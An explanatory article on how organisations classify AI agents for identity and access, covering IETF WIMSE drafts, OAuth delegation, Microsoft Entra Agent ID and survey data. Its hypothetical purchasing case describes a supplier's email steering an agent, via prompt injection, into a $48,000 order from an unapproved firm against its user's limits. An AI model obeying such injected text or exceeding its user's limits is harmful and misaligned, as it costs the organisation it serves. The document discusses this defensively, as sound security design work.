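# Should AI agents be classed as software workloads or as delegated actors?

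## What are the possible ways to class an AI agent?

An AI agent is software that works on a task until it has finished, repeatedly consulting a language model and using tools such as a web browser, database or ordering system. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists some likely uses inside companies: managing calendars, analysing security information, and developing and deploying software.

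An organisation that deploys an AI agent has to register it in its computer systems under some category. Computer security offers three established ones. The agent can be a workload (a running piece of software with its own identity), a service account (a standing, non-human account in a directory) or a delegated actor (an entity that acts with limited authority granted by an identifiable person or organisation). The law has a much older pair of categories. A court can treat the software as a tool that somebody used, or it can ask whether the software was an agent in the legal sense, meaning one who acts for another. Neither set of categories was designed for language models, and the choice within each affects what the logs record and who pays when something goes wrong.

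### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. To make an agent, a developer wraps the model in an ordinary program, which sends text to the model, reads the reply and carries out what the reply requests. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes the cycle in its documentation for developers:

1. The program sends the model the user's request, together with standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the conversation so far.
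2. The model returns text, a request to use one or more tools, or both.
3. The program runs the requested tools and adds the results to the conversation.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for as long as the model keeps requesting tools.
5. When a reply contains no tool request, the loop ends and the program returns that reply as the result.

In Anthropic's worked example, a user asks the model to fix the failing tests in one file of a software project. In the first turn, the model requests the command that runs the tests, and the program runs it and returns three failures. The model then requests the contents of two files. Next, it requests an edit and another run of the tests, which now pass. In the fourth turn, it writes a short report. The user gave only the goal, and the model selected each step after the previous result came back. Larger jobs can chain dozens of tool calls this way.

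*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the loop in which the request can come from a person, a scheduled job or another AI agent. A "tool" in the loop can itself be an agent, and either the model's output or the program's own logic can end the run.

One feature of the loop that bears on classification is the division of labour between model and program. The model selects an action, but the program performs it, so other systems deal with the program. Developers who use Anthropic's software can set the program to block certain tools, ask a person for approval, or stop after a given number of turns or amount of spending. If the program refuses a tool call, the model receives a rejection message and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. Kasselman and colleagues add that the model must never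 have access to the agent's credentials, which are the certificates or signed tokens that software uses to prove its identity.

The other feature is that everything the agent retrieves becomes input to its next decision. GitHub's *The agent loop* explains that the model in the company's coding agent receives the full conversation on every call, including all earlier tool calls and their results. An email the agent opens therefore reaches the model alongside the user's instructions. This makes prompt injection possible, where someone places text in material the agent reads and that text causes it to follow instructions other than its user's.

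### Identity, authentication and authorization

When the program in the loop contacts another system, that system has to determine who is calling and what the caller may do. NIST's *Glossary* defines identity as one or more attributes that distinguish a subject from all others in a particular setting. Examples include an employee number or the name of a program on a company's network. In authentication, a party proves its claim to an identity, for instance by showing that it controls a password or a cryptographic key. Authorization is the decision to grant access, which software usually makes by checking the party's attributes against a policy.

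In *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture*, Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig (2026) warn system designers not to treat successful authentication as implicit authorization, because a valid credential does not entitle its holder to every resource on the network. Similarly, an office badge proves that its holder is an employee, but a separate rule determines whether employees may enter the server room.

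These ideas fit software less neatly than they fit people. Under the NIST glossary, a subject can be a device, a program or a service, but the guidelines it accompanies use the term only for natural persons. Other NIST publications define authorization more broadly, as privileges granted to "a user, program, or process". Booth and colleagues separate the open questions about AI agents into categories. Under identification, they ask whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task. Under authentication, they ask what counts as strong proof of an agent's identity. Under authorization, one harder question is how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict, at deployment, which actions it will need to take.

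### Three technical classes

**Workload.** Salowey and colleagues define a workload as an "independently addressable and executable software entity". Their examples are microservices (small programs that together make up a larger application), containers, virtual machines and functions that run on demand in a cloud. A running copy may last a fraction of a second, to answer one request, or for years, as a database does. The category suits companies whose applications consist of many such pieces calling one another. For example, if one program on a shop's website takes orders and another holds the stock records, the stock program must verify that a request comes from the order program and then check which operations that program may perform. No employee is present to type a password, so the surrounding infrastructure issues each program a short-lived credential, often based on where and how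 the program is running.

Kasselman and colleagues place AI agents in this category outright. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, has since adopted their draft.

The older solution is to give software a **service account**, which is much like an employee's account. Microsoft describes it as a user account that administrators create to provide a "security context" for services on Windows Server. That context determines which files, machines and network resources the service can reach. A web server, for example, has to run day and night, whoever is logged in, and needs permission to read certain files. An administrator creates the account, assigns the permissions in advance and sets the web server to run under it.

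Google Cloud describes its own service accounts in similar terms, as non-human users for applications that must act "without end-user involvement". It advises customers to manage them differently from staff accounts, which change when their owner changes department and close when the owner leaves. A service account belongs to an application or a machine and should last as long as it does. An account for a travel-expenses application, for example, should go out of use when the application does. The account holds permissions and can outlast any particular run of the software.

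**Delegated actor.** In both of the cases above, the software does its own job with its own permissions. Delegation covers software that needs access to something belonging to a particular user. The standard example comes from OAuth 2.0, a widely used method for granting one application limited access to another, specified in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012). A late IETF draft of the standard describes a woman who keeps photographs on one website and wants a separate service to print them. She could give the printing service her password, but then it could do anything she can do. Under OAuth, she instead logs in to a server that the photo site trusts and approves the request. That server then gives the printing service an access token, a usually short-lived digital permit that states what its holder may do and often for whom.

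A later standard, the IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, distinguishes delegation from impersonation. In delegation, party A keeps its own identity while acting for party B, and both sides understand that A represents B. In impersonation, the other system cannot distinguish A from B. Software that acts only on its own behalf does neither. A printing service that logged in with its customer's password would be impersonating her, because the photo site would identify it as the customer.

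The same program can fit more than one of these categories. Google Cloud's definition of a service account refers to a workload that uses one. Salowey and colleagues call AI systems that act for a user or another service "a special case of delegated workloads", and they require that an agent's delegated actions be clearly distinguishable from those it takes on behalf of no user or service. Kasselman and colleagues define an agent as a workload, but they also require a user to delegate authority to an agent that acts on the user's behalf.

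An organisation that classes an agent has to decide which identity other systems will check and where the agent's permissions will come from. The question is seldom which of the three descriptions is true, since any agent that runs on a computer is a workload in the plain sense of the word. Its permissions can come from a policy about the program, a standing account, or a grant by a named person. A grant by a person suits an agent that answers one employee's email. An agent that works overnight on a company's security logs may have no individual user, and it would then be false to say that a person had delegated the work.

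### Tool and legal agent

The legal categories are based on people and their dealings. In the law of agency, a legal agent is a person who agrees to act for another person or organisation, called the principal, and under the principal's control. For example, when a company's buyer signs an order within the authority the company has given, the resulting contract is between the company and the supplier, and the buyer does not normally have to pay for the goods. Whether software can meet a definition that refers to a person who agrees is a separate question.

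A tool has no such role. A manager who faxes an order has placed it, and the law does not require the fax machine to agree to anything. Applying this reasoning to an AI agent takes one more step, because no human chose the exact words or purchase. The law treats the software's act as the act of a particular person, a step lawyers call attribution. Liability for harm can also be vicarious, meaning that an employer may have to pay for a wrong an employee committed. The comparison with employees is one reason the choice between tool and legal agent attracts attention.

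Computing and law share some vocabulary, which makes it easy to read a legal conclusion into a technical label. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* describes the party with delegated rights as an agent for the other only "in a sense". It also calls both parties principals, and Google Cloud calls a service account a principal because it can receive access to resources. In agency law, only the party being represented is the principal. "Authorization" in a computer system is a permission that software can check, while in law it concerns what one person allowed another to do.

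The technical label determines which systems the software may reach. The legal label helps to determine whom a contract binds and who must pay for a loss. In the printing example, the service's access token proves to the photo site that the customer allowed the service to fetch her pictures. If the service then prints a thousand copies instead of ten, the token doesn't determine the bill, which depends on what she ordered and the terms she accepted. If she had given an identical token to a friend's program or an employee's, the technical position would be the same, but the legal position might differ in each case.

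Software makes the access decision instantly, before the action, based on credentials and policy. A court makes its decision later, based on instructions, contracts and what the people involved did. The two decisions can conflict. An ordering system may accept a purchase the company had forbidden, because nobody had turned the prohibition into a setting. An expired credential may block a purchase the company had approved.

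An AI agent's instructions and its access permissions are likely to differ widely, because users state tasks in ordinary language. Kasselman and colleagues call the task a "mission" and expect a planning step to convert it into specific requests for access, but their specification does not cover how. The ordering system will therefore not enforce a spending limit in a user's message unless someone builds that connection. In a later legal dispute, access records may help a court establish what happened, and the permissions a company configured may bear on what it had authorised.

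### The purchasing example

An invented case makes these categories easier to compare. Alice works for a company that uses an AI agent for purchasing. She asks the agent to reorder parts, spending at most $5,000 and buying only from approved suppliers. During the task, the agent reads an email from a supplier. It then orders $48,000 of parts from a firm that is not on the approved list.

Those are all the fixed facts. They do not include what the email contained, which credentials the agent used, whether the ordering system enforced either of Alice's limits, or what the unapproved firm knew about them. The answers to several of the following questions depend on such details:

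- Did the agent have technical permission to place a $48,000 order with that firm, and if so, who granted it?
- Does the ordering system's record name Alice, the agent, a shared account, or some combination of them?
- Can an investigator establish whether the email caused the change of supplier and amount?
- Should the order have waited for a person's approval, and whose?
- Does the contract bind Alice's company, even though the order broke her instructions?
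- If the company loses money, must it bear the loss itself, or can it recover some from the agent's developer, from the sender of the email or from anyone else?
- Do any regulations impose duties on the company or the developer because of how they define the agent?

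## What follows from treating an agent as a workload?

A company that registers its purchasing agent as a workload gives the software its own name on the network and a way to prove it. When the agent places an order for Alice, the ordering system can tell that the agent sent it, not Alice or an unknown program. Much of the dispute over this classification is about how far the software's identity can also be used to decide what the agent may order.

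The draft by Kasselman and colleagues, which has a section headed "Agents are workloads", works out this approach in detail. It defines no new protocol, but describes how to combine existing standards into a conceptual model called an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). A company could spread the functions of AIMS over several products it already runs.

### History of the draft

Lombardo's *Assembly Required* traces the work to an IETF meeting in Montreal, where each group approached AI agents through its own standards and new proposals kept reinventing token formats. Lombardo, an identity specialist at Amazon's cloud division AWS, and Pieter Kasselman of Defakto Security concluded that the field already had the parts but no plan for assembling them. *Agent-to-Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman and Lombardo, January 2026) set out a first framework, for agents that deal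 with other agents only.

Version 00 of the broader draft followed on 2 March, with Yaroslav Rosomakho of Zscaler and Brian Campbell of Ping Identity as co-authors. In slides for an IETF session that month, Kasselman and colleagues listed the OAuth group, the WIMSE group and a new group as groups that could take it on. Nick Steele of OpenAI joined for version 01 on 30 March, and Aaron Parecki of Okta for version 02 on 1 June. By then Kasselman and colleagues had changed their description of the contents from "a model" to "best practices".

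The IETF chartered the WIMSE group in March 2024 to work on identity for software that spans several systems. The group discussed the draft by Kasselman and colleagues at a special meeting on 3 June, and version 03 appeared on 6 July. Later that month, at the IETF's meeting in Vienna, Rosomakho asked the group to adopt the draft, and Justin Richer, who chairs the group with Kasselman, promised a formal call for adoption. By 9 September, the IETF's public register listed the draft as adopted under a new name, draft-ietf-wimse-aims.

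Adoption commits the group to working on the text, but it does not mean that members agree with everything in it. Richer told the June meeting that the question was whether the problem was a useful one for WIMSE, not whether the draft was ready. Version 03 is also labelled "Informational", so it is not on track to become a binding standard. Even so, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which appeared on NIST's website in October, uses the same phrase outside the IETF.

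### How the identity layers work

In version 03, an agent gets exactly one WIMSE identifier. This is a line of text, in a format similar to a web address, that no other workload in the same trust domain shares. A trust domain is a set of systems that rely on the same authority to issue identities, often a single company or a division of one. The best-established form of the identifier comes from SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, which companies already use for ordinary software. The purchasing agent's might look like this:

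`spiffe://alices-company.example/purchasing/reorder-agent`

The part after the two slashes names the trust domain, and the rest names the workload. The identifier doesn't identify Alice or include a spending limit. It must stay the same for as long as the workload's identity lasts, because access policies and logs refer to it.

There is less agreement on how much software one identifier should cover. When the OAuth group reviewed the many agent proposals in June, participants asked whether they could "collapse this to WIMSE identities and be done", according to the IETF minutes. One proposal mentioned in the same minutes gives each running copy of a program its own identifier, separate from the one for its class. In Vienna, Karthik Rampalli described a related problem with sub-agents, which a main agent starts to do part of a job. Sub-agents often carry the main agent's identity, so every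 request appears to come from the main agent. If the purchasing agent started one helper to compare prices and another to place orders, the ordering system could not tell them apart.

Before an agent receives a credential, the issuing system checks the agent's program and the environment it runs in. Kasselman and colleagues call this step posture assessment. It can draw on measurements of the program's code, records of where the code came from, information from the cloud platform, or a statement by the operator. The results can determine whether the agent gets a credential, which identifier the credential contains and how long it lasts. Kasselman and colleagues let each company choose its checks and expect riskier uses to need several independent ones.

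A company might require the purchasing agent to run an approved version of its program on a particular group of servers. This check would catch an intruder who had replaced the program. It would probably not catch the effect of the supplier's email, which changes what the model reads but not the program.

An agent's credential contains its identifier, a public key and an expiry time, and the issuing authority signs all of it. The agent's program holds the matching private key, a secret number that it never has to send to anyone. WIMSE has two formats for the credential, a certificate and a signed token called a Workload Identity Token. A stolen copy of either is of little use without the private key. SPIFFE also offers a simpler token that anyone who holds it can use, so its main protection is that it expires quickly.

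**Proof of identity.** Next, the agent must prove to the ordering system that it controls the private key. One way is mutual TLS, a variant of the encryption that protects websites, in which both sides present a certificate instead of only the server. But company networks often route traffic through gateways that end one encrypted connection and open another, so the ordering system receives the gateway's certificate instead of the agent's.

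For these cases the agent can sign each message. A WIMSE Proof Token, for example, ties the agent's signature to the intended recipient, an expiry time and the agent's credential. The signature stays with the message through the gateway. But someone who captures a signed message may be able to send it again, which the encrypted connection prevents, so Kasselman and colleagues want recipients to check for repeats and tokens to expire quickly.

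**Renewal.** The issuing system replaces each credential before it expires and can repeat the posture checks each time. An agent that fails them, or that the company has switched off, gets no new credential and soon loses access. Short lifetimes thus remove much of the need for a list of cancelled credentials. For problems that cannot wait until the next renewal, the authors recommend the Shared Signals Framework, a standard for sending security warnings between systems, so that a recipient can cut off access at once.

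### API keys and the language model

Many programs identify themselves to online services with a static API key, a long string that the service issues once and the program sends with every request. Kasselman and colleagues call this an "antipattern" for agents. Anyone who obtains the string can use it, and the service can verify only that the caller has a valid key, which several programs may share. Such keys also tend to stay valid for a long time, because replacing one means finding and updating every program that uses it.

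As an alternative, the authors favour workload identity federation for outside services. The agent presents a credential from its own company's systems, and the service exchanges it for a short-lived one that it accepts. OpenAI, Anthropic and the data company Snowflake have introduced this for access to their platforms, and Lombardo cites them as evidence that the AIMS model works in practice. These examples show that large vendors can do without static keys, but the three versions differ, as Richer pointed out in Vienna, so a company that uses all three still has three arrangements to maintain.

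The rule that the language model must never have access to the credentials defends against prompt injection. The model can write out anything it can read, so instructions in an email could lead it to put a key in a reply or a web request. If the key exists only in the surrounding program, no instruction to the model can extract it directly.

A model without the key can still get the program to use it. In the purchasing example, the supplier's email could lead the model to request a $48,000 order, and the program would sign and send it with a valid credential, so nothing would need to be stolen. Songbo Bu, a participant on the WIMSE mailing list, suggested in *Re: Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth* (2026) keeping credentials behind a separate component that receives narrow requests from the model's side and can refuse them under its own policy. That component would stop the order if its policy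 barred unapproved suppliers, but would let it through if the policy only checked that the agent may place orders.

### The case that AI is software

Kasselman opened the June meeting with the reasons for writing the draft. According to the notes, the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), Kasselman argued that fear and uncertainty about AI had created an illusion that everything about it was new, which led people to keep inventing "AI" protocols. The notes include the lines "AI is software" and "we are not starting from scratch". Kasselman added that people must settle how to identify an agent before they can reason about its permissions. In Vienna, Rosomakho said that people sometimes wrongly treat agents as humans.

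Treating an agent as a workload is persuasive for identification. An ordering system that receives a request over the network needs to identify which program sent it, and it makes little difference whether that program used a language model first. Ni and Liu (2026) had separately reached a similar position by February in *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents*, a Huawei draft that also proposes using WIMSE to give agents their own identities.

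The argument is weaker for permissions, and Lombardo's own account of how agents differ from other workloads suggests why. An agent decides which tools to call only once it is running, and a single task often involves systems that other organisations control. An administrator can read the code of an ordinary stock-checking program and list the operations it will need, but the operations the purchasing agent needs depend on what the model decides after reading the day's emails. Some researchers therefore think agents resemble people more than programs, at least for designing controls.

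Lombardo also describes every component of AIMS as an existing standard, a mature draft or an OpenID specification already in use. That overstates the maturity of the WIMSE parts. In July the credential format was in the group's final round of review, and the IETF minutes from Vienna record no progress on the Proof Token since the spring meeting in Shenzhen. The group's chairs had held off on adopting the agent draft because this work was unfinished, writing on their IETF slides, "We're getting things out the door first!" SPIFFE and OAuth are widely used, so a company can build much of the design today, but it may have to revise the newer pieces.

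The six authors work for companies that sell identity, security, cloud or AI services, and some have an obvious interest in the reuse of standards their products support. But the demand seems genuine. Paul Carleton, who works on a protocol for connecting models to tools, told the June meeting that every conversation with large companies eventually turned to how to authenticate agents.

### When is workload identity enough?

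Kasselman and colleagues require delegation when an agent acts for a user, and they add OAuth to workload identity to provide it. Alice would log in to the company's authorization server and approve the agent's access to the ordering system. The agent would then use its workload credential to prove its identity to the same server, and would receive an access token that can name both Alice and the agent. An agent that isn't acting for a user can use the same credential to get a token for itself.

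In this design, an agent is both a workload and a delegated actor. The first role supports the second because, without a reliable identity for the software, Alice could approve access for one program and a different program could collect the token.

Combining workload identity with delegation matters because workload identity alone gives everyone who uses the agent the same permissions. Suppose some managers may spend up to $50,000 through a purchasing agent, while Alice may spend up to $10,000. If the ordering system can identify only the agent, the agent's limit has to be at least $50,000, and that limit applies to Alice's requests too. With delegation, the system can apply Alice's own limit.

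Yaron Sheffer, who works on WIMSE's specification for signed messages, supported the draft at the June meeting but said it felt like a "shopping list of standards". Sheffer mainly complained that the authors never explained when a company needs both halves of the design. In the meeting's chat (IETF, 2026), Sheffer asked whether a company could do everything on its internal network "with just WIMSE tools", or whether an agent would also need OAuth to call a tool there. Campbell agreed that the draft should answer this.

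Sheffer's written review, which Bu quotes in full, compares OAuth with the simpler way ordinary workloads handle requests. When one workload calls another, the recipient verifies the caller's identity and decides for itself whether to allow the request. This takes one exchange of messages and no further infrastructure. OAuth adds an authorization server, which somebody has to run and protect. Sheffer saw reasons agents might need OAuth: their permissions change from task to task, authority may pass through several parties, and requests may cross from one trust domain to another. Sheffer considered these arguments valid but objected that readers had to work them out for themselves.

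The review proposed two tiers. Workload identity would suffice for calls within one trust domain where the agent acts for nobody else, and OAuth would be used when the recipient needs information about a delegation. An agent that scans security logs overnight would fall in the first tier and Alice's purchasing agent in the second.

At the Vienna meeting, Campbell described a different boundary, with OAuth outside the trust domain and WIMSE inside it. The remark was about the Proof Token and was not a formal reply to Sheffer, but the two rules lead to different choices for Alice, whose order involves a delegation but never leaves the company. The difference may be smaller than it seems, because Campbell's boundary would also put transaction tokens inside the domain, and this newer format carries information about the user from one internal program to the next. An engineer choosing what to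 install would need to know which rule to follow, but version 03 includes neither.

### Agents from outside vendors

Sheffer's other major objection is that workload identity suits a company that builds its own software, runs it on its own machines and can inspect both. But companies increasingly buy or rent agents, and Sheffer expected some to combine agents from several vendors in a kind of marketplace. These companies may be unable to examine an agent's code, put a credential in it or control when its identity begins and ends.

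Treating an agent as a workload is difficult at almost every layer when a vendor runs the agent. If Alice's company rents its purchasing agent, the program runs on the vendor's servers, so the company's issuing system cannot measure the code and has to accept the vendor's description of it. The vendor may update the software without notice. It may also serve many customers from the same program, in which case an identifier for the program alone would not show which customer it was working for.

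*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an August draft from Anthropic, adapts AIMS to platforms that host many agents for each customer. The platform keeps a separate issuing authority for each customer account and gives each agent an identifier that it never reassigns. The customer's authorization server needs to be configured only once to trust that issuer. After that, the platform can create new agents without registering each one with the customer. An agent obtains an access token by presenting a statement signed by the issuer.

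This makes rented agents identifiable and solves the problem of registering thousands of short-lived ones. It also moves responsibility for vouching for an agent from the company that uses it to the company that sells it. The signature shows which of the vendor's agents is calling, but the customer would have to rely on trust or a contract to ensure that the agent runs the software they expect.

Chains of agents across several organisations are harder still. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, argues that the existing mechanisms assume a single trust domain and only a few steps of delegation. But Lombardo describes agents as "cross-domain by default". If Lombardo is right, the setting where workload identity is strongest may not be typical for agents.

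### When does an agent look like a workload?

Richer, speaking as an individual and not as chair, told the June meeting that one of the trickiest tasks for such a document is to cover the cases it works for and leave out the others. The notes then record the question: "When your agent looks like a workload", what does that look like? The wording implies that some agents don't look like workloads. Version 03 came out a month later, and the table compares it with the main requests in Sheffer's review.

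| Sheffer's request, 3 June | Version 03, 6 July |
|---|---|
| Forbid the language model access to credentials | Rule included |
| Define when workload identity suffices without OAuth | No tiers |
| Discuss agents that companies buy or rent | No discussion in the main text |
| Cover the retirement of agents, and how long to keep their identifiers for investigators | Only first issue and renewal |
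| Mention live checks, tied to individual messages | Checks at issue and renewal only |
| Clarify the status of the document | A short section on status; still "Informational" |
| Include a shared format for policies across domains, or justify leaving it out | Still out of scope, as too specific to each deployment |

The authors accepted the most concrete security request but left both larger questions about scope open. They also did not narrow their definition in response to Richer, so version 03 still classes every agent as a workload, whoever runs it and wherever it runs.

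Several people at the Vienna meeting objected to this. One asked whether the authors could separate the terms "agent" and "workload", and another opposed the work at that stage because it "conflates definition". A supporter of adoption also wanted clearer definitions. A participant named Pam doubted that all agents are workloads and asked, as an example, whether a program with only a client ID and a secret is a workload.

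A client ID and secret are roughly a username and password that a service issues to a program. A developer can paste them into an agent's settings in a minute. The agent is a workload in the sense that it is a running program, but no system has inspected it, and anyone who copies the secret can pose as it. The protections that Kasselman and colleagues describe all come from the infrastructure around the program, so calling the agent a workload doesn't add any of them.

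One practical answer to Richer's question, then, is that an agent looks like a workload when the organisation relying on its identity controls, or can at least verify, where it runs. An in-house agent on company servers meets this condition easily. One on an employee's laptop might, since Rosomakho suggested in June that device-management software could supply the posture checks. A rented agent meets it only as far as the vendor provides evidence. The boundaries were still under discussion in November, when identifying AI agents was a recurring theme of the IETF's meeting in San Francisco. Flanagan (2026) later asked, in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, why people want to identify agents and what doing so means for those on whose behalf the agents act.

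## What follows from giving an agent a service account or its own directory entry?

A company can also put its purchasing agent in its directory, the central list of accounts that its other systems use, and assign permissions to that entry. The traditional way is to use a service account, which takes little work. But if several programs share the account, the ordering system can't identify which one placed an order. Microsoft now offers a directory entry made for AI agents, which gives each agent its own name and lists a person responsible for it.

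### Service accounts and shared secrets

An administrator assigns a service account's permissions in advance, and the program that uses the account often proves its identity with a static key or password. The account doesn't need such a secret, and Google Cloud advises customers to use other authentication methods whenever possible.

Suppose Alice's company already has a service account for a program that reorders stock every night. An engineer can copy that account's key into the new agent's settings, and the agent can start placing orders the same day. Nobody has to change the ordering system or work out which permissions the agent needs.

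When the agent then orders $48,000 of parts, the ordering system records only the shared account. The record doesn't show whether the order came from the agent, the nightly program or a second agent with the same key. It also doesn't name Alice, who never logged in to the ordering system, or show whether the order came from her request or one a colleague made ten minutes earlier. The agent's own logs may contain some of this information, but they help only if someone kept them and can match them to the order.

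When the agent and the nightly program share an account, replacing the key in an emergency to stop the agent also stops the program until someone updates its settings. The account must also have every permission that any of its users needs, so the agent gets permissions that only the nightly program requires. Google Cloud also warns that a person who obtains the key can misuse the account while concealing their identity.

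### How common are shared accounts?

The most detailed recent figures come from Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, a report by the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association. The CSA ran the survey online in January 2026 and received 228 responses from IT and security professionals. Aembit, which sells access management for agents and workloads, paid for the survey and helped to write the questions. Respondents could give more than one answer about how their organisation represents an agent's identity:

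| Identity the agent acts under | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Application or workload identity | 52% |
| Shared or generic service account | 43% |
| The agent's own dedicated identity | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

These results show that shared accounts are common and that many organisations mix several methods. They don't show that most AI agents borrow an identity, as Baron says in the heading, because they count organisations rather than agents. An organisation with one agent on a shared account and fifty on their own identities would appear in both rows.

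The 52% figure also doesn't mean that half of organisations use the short-lived credentials described in the IETF drafts. Only 37% said they replaced agents' credentials at least weekly, while 9% did so rarely or never and 33% didn't know.

Set-up time may explain some of the sharing. 17% of respondents said that implementing and maintaining authentication for a typical agent takes less than a day, 23% said one to three days and 27% said four days or more. The rest were unsure. Baron suggests that shared accounts and long-lived credentials can become "pragmatic shortcuts" when the work takes several days.

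The Cloud Security Alliance's press release *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of organisations in its survey can't clearly tell the actions of agents from those of people. In the detailed results, 32% could do so "very clearly". The 68% covers all the others, and may include organisations that can do it fairly well. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to the context or the initiator, although only 25% agreed strongly.

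An earlier CSA survey, which collected 285 responses in September and October 2025, found that 44% "use or plan to use" static API keys to authenticate agents, and 43% use or plan to use usernames and passwords (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The first figure is the source of the common claim that 44% of organisations already authenticate agents with static keys. Strata Identity, an identity company that paid for the survey and helped write it, repeats both figures without mentioning that they include plans. It adds that 35% rely on shared service accounts, a figure that may also include plans.

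Tracing results were worse in that survey, where only 28% could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system across all environments. Its test was stricter than the one in Baron's survey, which may explain much of the gap. Both sponsors sell products that address the problems they asked about, and neither survey is precise enough to show how many agents run on shared accounts.

### Microsoft's directory entry for agents

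Microsoft's directory service, Entra ID, has long represented applications with an entry called a service principal, which works much like a service account. Microsoft now recommends against using one for an AI agent, saying that service principals suit "static, deterministic workloads" and that nobody has to take responsibility for them. It also recommends against ordinary user accounts, because agents can't satisfy sign-in checks meant for people and the routine for closing the accounts of people who leave might remove an agent's access by mistake.

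Its alternative, Entra Agent ID, starts with a blueprint, a template that records the kind of agent it is for, who published it and which permissions all agents of that kind share. The company then uses the blueprint to create an agent identity for each agent. In Microsoft's example, one "Sales Assistant Agent" blueprint produces separate identities for teams in North America, South America and several other parts of the business. An administrator can disable one of these agents or all of them at once.

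An agent identity has its own identifier and can have its own permissions, but it has no credentials. When the agent needs access to a system, its software uses the blueprint's credentials to obtain a token for that identity. The token and the logs show the agent identity as the party making the request. Microsoft still logs the activity under the older categories of application and user, but a field called agentType marks it as an agent's.

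This arrangement reduces the number of secrets, but anyone who steals a blueprint's credentials can act as every agent created from it. Microsoft therefore treats the number of blueprints as a security decision. In its best practices, the company recommends managed identities, which leave no stored secret to steal, or certificates that customers replace at least once a year. It accepts ordinary secrets only for development and testing.

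Every blueprint and agent identity must also have a sponsor when the company creates it. The sponsor is a person or group accountable for the agent's purpose and for deciding whether the company still needs it. A technical administrator, whom Microsoft calls the owner, is optional. If an employee creates an agent through an application and names no sponsor, Microsoft's system makes that employee the sponsor. Customers can have sponsorship transfer automatically when a sponsor changes jobs or leaves. An agent on a shared service account may have no one accountable for it, so an investigator may not know whom to contact.

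Microsoft has released Agent ID for general use and is moving customers' agents to it. According to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a website that tracks changes to the company's documentation, automatic migration began in September 2026 for agents made with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's agent-building tool.

### An account like an employee's

Some systems accept only users, so an agent that needs a mailbox or a place in a Teams chat can have a second directory entry, called an agent's user account. Each account belongs permanently to one agent identity. Microsoft writes that this account "is actually a user, functioning as a digital worker." One of its examples is an AI sales representative that answers email, appears in the company's address list and has a human manager in the organisation chart.

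Unlike an employee's account, the agent's account has no password and can sign in only through its agent identity, and Microsoft bars it from privileged administrator roles. But it can join groups and inherit their permissions. If Alice's company added the purchasing agent to the purchasing staff's group so it could read their shared files, the agent would also get the group's other access, including access intended for experienced buyers.

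Deleting an agent may not remove its user account. According to Microsoft's FAQ, the account stays in the directory after the agent's identity is deleted. The account can no longer sign in, but it isn't marked as disabled, and an administrator has to delete it manually.

### Putting the owner in the credential

The Huawei draft by Ni and Liu also gives agents identities separate from those of users and devices. Microsoft records the agent's sponsor in the customer's directory, whereas Ni and Liu propose a "dual-identity credential" that contains the identifiers and public keys of both the agent and its owner. A system that receives the credential can check both without access to the directory of the company that sent the agent.

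The draft offers three ways to issue the credential. The owner can sign the agent's request before the agent submits it, a gateway can hold the request until the owner approves it, or the issuing server can contact the owner separately. In the draft's network access example, a server that recognises only the agent might treat it as a guest, but if the credential also identifies an employee in research and development, the server can put the agent on that department's network.

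Ni and Liu's proposal would help when Alice's agent deals with a supplier, which can't look up a sponsor in her company's directory. It does less to show who asked for a particular order, because the owner signs when the agent receives its credential, not each time the agent acts, and the owner can be a whole organisation or an automated policy system. The proposal also leaves open whether the agent inherits its user's permissions. It is an individual draft that no IETF group has to follow, while companies can already use Microsoft's product.

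### Permissions that outlast the task

A directory entry and the permissions an administrator assigns directly to it normally exist before a task begins and remain after it ends. Microsoft warns that such grants create "standing privilege that persists indefinitely". Microsoft's planning guide also describes the access of agents that work without a signed-in user as "broad, tenant-wide", meaning that it can extend across a customer's whole directory.

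Microsoft's main remedy is the access package, a bundle of permissions with an approval step and an end date. As the date approaches, the sponsor receives a notice and can request an extension or let the access lapse. The company also recommends that sponsors confirm every 6 to 12 months that each agent is still needed. According to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a policy in preview for forgotten agents notifies the owners after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455.

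These controls work well for agents that a company has abandoned. They do much less to limit an agent in regular use, because they work over weeks or months and Alice's task might take ten minutes. When the supplier's email arrives, her agent could have an attentive sponsor, a recent review and an access package with weeks left, and still have permission to place the $48,000 order.

A company could instead create an identity for each task and delete it afterwards. Microsoft describes this as an option for some multi-agent systems, but warns that creating identities during a task causes unpredictable delays. It considers one identity per meeting or document impractical at high volume, and recommends that agents in those cases share identities while the application tracks sessions separately. An investigator then can't use the directory to tell one task from another and has to rely on the application's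 records, as with a service account.

Faster expiry would protect the company between tasks, when a thief or a faulty agent might use permissions that nobody needs. It would not have stopped Alice's order, because the agent placed it during the task. Preventing that order requires narrower permissions, such as a $5,000 limit or a block on unapproved suppliers. An administrator can assign those to a directory entry if the ordering system supports them. As with a workload identity, the same restrictions then apply to everyone who uses the agent.

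### Who gave the instruction?

Giving an agent its own account avoids the false record created when software logs in as an employee. For example, Microsoft's *Entrabot Identity Research* describes an agent that runs on a user's computer, sends Teams messages from its own account and records its actions under its own identifier. A colleague who receives a message can see that the agent sent it, but can't tell from the sender's name who, if anyone, told the agent to write it.

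The sponsor's name doesn't show who gave the agent an instruction. If the head of purchasing sponsors Alice's agent, an investigator who looks up the agent in the directory will find the head of purchasing's name for every order, including those Alice requested. The investigator will have someone to contact, but could easily mistake the person responsible for the agent's existence for the person who gave the instruction.

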